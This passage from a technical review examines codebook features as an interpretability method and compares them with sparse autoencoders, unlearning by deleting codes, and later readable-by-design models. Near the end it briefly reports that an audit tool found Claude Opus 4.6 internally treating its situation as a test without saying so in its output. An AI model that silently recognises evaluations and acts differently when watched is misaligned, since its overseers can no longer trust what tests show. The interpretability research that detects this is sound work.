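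This comparison favours the codes. Tamkin and colleagues selected codes that looked readable, then wrote the patterns to fit them. They did not run the reverse test, starting with the most readable neurons and looking for codes to match. The preprint acknowledges a possible slight bias, but argues that searching "all 410 million neurons" for the best competitor makes up for some of it. That figure is the model's parameter count; with 24 layers and the usual four neurons per dimension, it has about 98,000 MLP neurons. Searching them all still gave the neurons an advantage, but it can't correct for choosing the concepts based on the codes. The patterns were also imperfect (the one for countries missed some names and spellings), which probably made both codes and neurons look less precise than they were.

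The experiment shows that some codes detect simple properties of text much better than any single neuron does, but not how common such codes are. Tamkin and colleagues found that most codes in the one-layer model had a comprehensible meaning. Many in the larger model did not, and they give no percentage. Even on TokFSM, where every feature is known, some codes had no discernible pattern. The researchers suggest using larger codebooks, or looking for groups of codes that are regularly on together and may jointly represent one feature. Using groups would give up some of the simplicity of one code per feature, which was much of the method's appeal.

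### Steering the output

In the steering experiments, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes in the language models also affect what the models write. To find codes for topics, they picked out those that were on for more than half of the tokens in a passage, then kept the ones that were often on in other passages about the same subject. They switched these codes on at every token of the prompt and of the text the model generated.

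They did this in two ways. In the one-code version, a topic code replaces the least similar of the eight codes the head would have used. In the all-codes version, eight copies of the topic code replace all eight. Neither version changes heads that have no topic code. The table gives the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic. For TinyStories, Tamkin and colleagues reported only the one-code version.

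| Model | Topic | Unsteered | One code | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |
| TinyStories | Dragon | 2.5 | 65.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Slide | 2.5 | 95.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Friend | 42.5 | 75.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Flower | 0.0 | 90.0 | – |
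| TinyStories | Fire | 2.5 | 100.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Baby | 0.0 | 90.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Princess | 40.0 | 87.5 | – |

Most of these effects are too large to be chance, but the one-code results for movies and songs are less certain. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. With so few texts, a rise from 20% to 32.5% could easily be chance.

Even when a topic's code was on from the start, the model often introduced the topic many words into the text, at a point where it fit. With video-game codes on, the Wikipedia model continued an opening about a war by describing a game and its good reviews. A code that only made one word more likely at every position would not obviously have this effect.

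Tamkin and colleagues detected topics roughly, by matching short word lists. The video game list contains only "game", so a report of a baseball game would count. The football list includes "player", "trophy" and "league", which occur in articles about many sports. The princess list includes "king", which also matches "looking" and "asking" unless the pattern requires whole words. That might be why 40% of the unsteered stories counted as being about princesses.

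Word lists also don't measure whether the text makes sense. Tamkin and colleagues note that the steered TinyStories output is often incoherent, though the topics mostly appear in grammatical sentences. In one story about a slide, the hero is a big cake that wants to escape and explore the world. They did not measure coherence, so it is unknown how much is lost as the success rate rises. The loss could be considerable in the all-codes version, which discards everything else the affected heads would have contributed.

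The preprint presents switching codes as simpler than earlier steering methods, which add a vector to the activations and require the user to find a suitable strength for it. Codes have a fixed length, but choosing between one copy and eight is still partly a choice of strength. Eight perpendicular codes of equal length add up to a vector $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as long as one of them, whereas eight copies of the same code add up to a vector eight times as long. The all-codes version may therefore work better partly because its vector is longer. The preprint does not test how much of the improvement comes from this extra length, and it does not compare codes with a steering vector or with asking for the topic in the prompt. Later researchers made such comparisons for sparse autoencoders.

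Tamkin and colleagues added experiments on steering pronoun gender in the 2024 conference version. These usefully complement topic steering because a topic can come up almost anywhere in a text, while a change of pronoun has to take effect at particular words. The preprint had left steering sentiment, style and logical flow to future work.

### Speed

Codebooks also slow a model down, because every head compares its output with 10,000 codes at each token. In the 410-million-parameter model, this takes about 246 million multiplications per token, on top of roughly 400 million for the rest of the network. Tamkin and colleagues measured the slowdown on one A100 GPU, with and without FAISS, a software library that quickly finds the most similar vectors in a list.

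| Model | No codebooks (tokens per second) | Codebooks with FAISS | Codebooks without FAISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters | 57.5 | 37.4 | 27.9 |
| 410M parameters | 14.8 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

Even with the faster search, the larger model ran at less than half its original speed. Tamkin and colleagues considered this acceptable where interpretability or control matters more than speed, and expected approximate search and specialised GPU code to narrow the gap. But any remaining slowdown would affect every run, because a codebook model learns to depend on its codebooks and needs them for every token. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is trained on a frozen model and can be removed once the analysis is finished.

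## What later research kept, tested and left behind

### How sparse autoencoders became the standard tool

The largest codebook model that Tamkin and colleagues trained has 410 million parameters. Seven months after the codebook preprint, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presented sparse autoencoders that researchers at Anthropic had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The autoencoders represented activations from the middle of the model using up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Tamkin was a co-author, but much of his later work at Anthropic was about how people use Claude.

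In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the top-k rule to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*). The rule resembles the selection step in a codebook, but they took it from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), published ten years before codebook features.

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of codebook models with SAEs, so the preference for SAEs does not appear to come from an experiment in which they did better. Tamkin co-wrote the Claude paper, which shows that he had joined work on frozen models but not why he did.

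SAEs have some well-documented practical advantages over codebooks. Researchers can train an SAE on any model whose activations they can record, and their findings describe the model that people actually use, whereas a codebook version of Claude 3 Sonnet would have been a different model. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Ablating Transformers* that codebooks slow a model down and make it less compatible with existing software. Researchers can also share trained SAEs. For example, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) took the SAEs they needed for comparison in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope. Researchers also had common benchmarks for SAEs. We can infer fairly safely that these advantages led researchers to choose SAEs over codebooks.

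SAEs also reduce a model's accuracy. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a forum comment (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI's figure for its GPT-4 SAE was about a tenth. Inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which is necessary to trace a computation through them, may reduce accuracy further. But this loss affects only the analysis, not the model's users.

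### Training for the output while the model stays frozen

Part of the accuracy problem comes from the standard SAE loss, which rewards an accurate copy of the activation whether or not the rest of the network uses what is copied. Codebook training has an advantage here because its main loss measures how well the model predicts. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tried to get the same advantage without changing the model. They contrast their approach with that of Tamkin and colleagues, who trained the model's weights along with the codebook.

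Their method inserts the SAE's output into the frozen model in place of the original activation and lets the remaining layers run. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y) + \phi\,\lVert f \rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the original model's prediction for the next token, $\hat{y}$ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and $f$ holds the feature strengths. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with $\phi$ setting its weight.

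With this loss, the SAE could still produce the right prediction by making the later layers do a computation that the original model never does. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version with an extra penalty that keeps the activations in all later layers close to the original ones. The table compares three SAEs for the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, chosen because they raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

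| SAE trained to | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An SAE trained on the output needed well under half as many active features as a standard SAE for the same loss. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAEs twice the data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably improve them, so extra compute does not explain the gap. The loophole did affect the purely output-trained SAE, since inserting it moved activations in the later layers much further from the original ones. Its features also varied from one random seed to another. The version with the extra penalty mostly avoided the shift in activations, and its features scored at least as high as the standard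 SAE's on an automated test of interpretability.

The experiment by Braun and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to testing whether codebooks needed a retrained model, but it only partly answers the question. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the model, accuracy on Wikipedia text was 15 percentage points lower, even with codebooks trained on the language-modelling loss. But they had put 384 codebooks into one network, whereas Braun and colleagues inserted one SAE at a time, and its features could vary in strength. Either difference could explain why a frozen model worked in one case and not the other. Testing a single codebook trained with Braun and colleagues' loss would help show which one mattered.

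### Deleting codes to remove a topic

The most direct reuse of codebook features is *CodeUnlearn*, in which Wu and colleagues deleted codes to make a model forget a topic. Codebook features require retraining the model, which is an advantage for unlearning. If the codebook were attached to a frozen model, anyone could remove it and recover the deleted knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained the model and codebook together so that the later layers would depend on the codes.

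They used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to translate books from English to French. They put one codebook of 25,000 codes in the third layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. Eight codes were active at a time. Borrowing from SAEs, they also added a linear layer with a ReLU before the codebook and another linear layer after it.

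To find the codes for "love", they took 500 sentences containing the word and made a copy of each with "love" replaced by an unrelated word. They counted how often each code was among the closest matches in the two sets, and deleted the codes that were significantly more frequent in the originals. When they widened the search from the 8 closest codes to the 104 closest, they deleted more codes, up to 207 for "love".

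The next table shows the resulting damage as measured by METEOR, a score that compares a translation with a reference, allowing for synonyms and word order. Zero means no damage, 100% means the model has lost everything it gained from the translation training, and anything above 100% means it is worse than before the training.

| Topic | Codes deleted | Loss on the topic (%) | Loss on other sentences (%) |
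|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 207 | 117.76 | 57.82 |
| Wish | 217 | 249.51 | 94.51 |
| Julien | 255 | 138.47 | 64.38 |
| Captain | 137 | 140.71 | 9.04 |
| Poor | 151 | 70.78 | 12.48 |
| White | 179 | 218.04 | 22.99 |
| Black | 190 | 138.04 | 2.15 |

Removing "love" erased more than half of what the model had learned about translating unrelated text, and removing "wish" erased nearly all of it. Wu and colleagues describe the effect on unrelated text as minimal, which is fair for "captain" and perhaps for "black". But on BARTScore, which uses a language model to judge the translation, the loss for "black" was 97% on other sentences and only 63% on the topic itself.

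The selection test may be part of the problem. It accepted any code that passed at the 5% level, and Wu and colleagues mention no correction for testing many codes at once, so some codes were probably selected by chance. Others may have several meanings. Removing "love" also damaged sentences with "like", which is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to remove the surrounding concept as well as the word.

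The percentages also make the forgetting look more complete than it is, because they are relative to the gain from training. After the deletion, the METEOR score was 0.39 for sentences about love and 0.42 for the rest. When 133 codes for the name "Julien" were deleted, the model wrote "M. Rochester" in its place, apparently after the character in *Jane Eyre*.

### Codebooks on frozen models

Other researchers kept discrete codes but did not retrain the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) converted the sparse autoencoder representation of each attention head's output into whole-number codes. They could then identify the heads involved in a task within seconds by finding those whose codes differed between examples of the task and counterexamples.

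In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave each token a single code, computed from one layer, and trained a decoder to predict a later layer's activations from the codes. The decoder also receives the earlier layer's unquantized vectors, so the codes are not a true bottleneck. To test a code, they removed its direction from the representation of a sentence and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 93% for the RoBERTa model, compared with 50% for the corresponding sparse autoencoder. For BERT, it fell less for the codes (36%) than for the sparse autoencoder (44%).

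The 93% figure corresponds to an accuracy of 6% on a choice between positive and negative, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing the direction must therefore have flipped most of the classifier's answers, which shows that the direction affected them but not that the information was gone. A simpler codebook trained on one layer did almost as well, at 92.8%, so the cross-layer design contributed little in this case.

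Yu and colleagues used a similar one-code-per-token method, with a quantizer taken from the VQ-VAE, to sort activations into groups. Its main advantage over k-means clustering was that it used less memory, 2.5 gigabytes instead of 17.5 for 500,000 tokens. Codebook features were unusual because the network had to compute with its codes, which neither Yu's method nor k-means requires.

### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

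*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs, by then the standard tool, were not competitive, either at this or at detecting concepts. The best detection method was to average the activations for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it. The steering experiments by Tamkin and colleagues did not compare codes with prompting or finetuning, so codes might not have done any better than SAEs.

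Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a feature that is active when a topic appears in the input does not necessarily make the model write about that topic. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. This applies to codebooks too, since Tamkin and colleagues also picked topic codes by when they were active.

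In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. The team had tested SAE features for detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. An ordinary linear classifier on the activations was nearly perfect, while classifiers built on SAE features did worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team still thought SAEs were useful for exploring a model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for the same use in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a classifier, but this doesn't help find concepts that nobody has thought of.

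This seems right, and the role is more modest than many people had hoped. It also suggests that steering towards "football" or "dragon" was not a good test of what codebooks could add, because the researchers had already named the topic.

### The return of models trained to be readable

Dissatisfaction with SAEs made it more attractive to build interpretability into the model. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, the clearest successor to codebook features, Ferrao and colleagues trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on TinyStories. They call codebook features closely related to their own work. During training, extra gating weights choose the $k$ most relevant neurons or attention heads for the current input and switch off the others. The model runs both with and without this restriction, and the loss adds the two prediction errors. Removing the gates after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

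Removing the gates after training avoids the slowdown at inference that Ferrao and colleagues criticise in codebook models. They report that tasks involved smaller parts of the network and that neurons became more specialised, without a significant loss in language modelling. Surprisingly, total activation rose, so the model was less sparse overall. They also fault Tamkin and colleagues for relying mainly on qualitative evidence, but this criticism undersells the precision tests on TokFSM and Wikipedia text. The drawback of removing the gates is that the finished model, unlike a codebook model, is unrestricted and can spread information over any number of neurons.

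Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept the restriction on the hidden state in *TopK Language Models*. At chosen layers, their model keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the hidden state, so the state itself resembles the features of a top-k SAE. They wanted to avoid an ambiguity that arises when a model is analysed afterwards. If an SAE has no feature for some concept, nobody can tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it. Codebook features avoid this ambiguity in the same way. Unlike codes, the remaining entries keep their strengths.

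OpenAI's approach restricts the connections between neurons. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to zero, so that each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could isolate the parts of the network responsible. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. Sparse weights address a limitation of codebooks, which make it easy to see which signals are present but reveal little about how one layer's codes produce the next layer's.

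Gao and colleagues estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as ordinary models of equal ability, a far larger increase than codebooks require. They had not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. None of these projects has shown that a model can be both readable by design and competitive at large scale.

### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

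SAEs remain in wide use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists them among the foundations of most current interpretability tools, along with transcoders, single directions in the residual stream, and models that describe activations in words. But the larger goal that SAEs served has become a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a move at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim used to be a full account of a model in terms of interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

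One of Anthropic's newer tools uses a different discrete bottleneck, English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In effect, English is the codebook, so nobody has to work out afterwards what its entries mean. The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, a description can read well without being faithful, so they checked their findings with other methods.

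In November 2026, researchers raised a more basic challenge by questioning whether neurons need replacing at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main job. He warns that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

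A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much weak activations matter. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. One argument for on-off codes was that weak activations might hide information, and this result makes that less of a concern.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, although the neuron would count as polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once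 about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering them with trained methods, but that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

These findings weaken the original case for codebooks more than any result about SAEs does. Tamkin and colleagues judged both codes and neurons by the text that activates them, and by that measure the "John" neuron would look imprecise. Each neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so an ordinary MLP block already contains something like a codebook whose codes vary in strength. However, the newer studies used much larger models than the one with 410 million parameters, and they do not show that its neurons were equally readable. In *Datasets Determine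 the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters expects some of the work by Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues to transfer to the leading companies' models, but points out that nobody outside those companies can check while the architectures remain secret.
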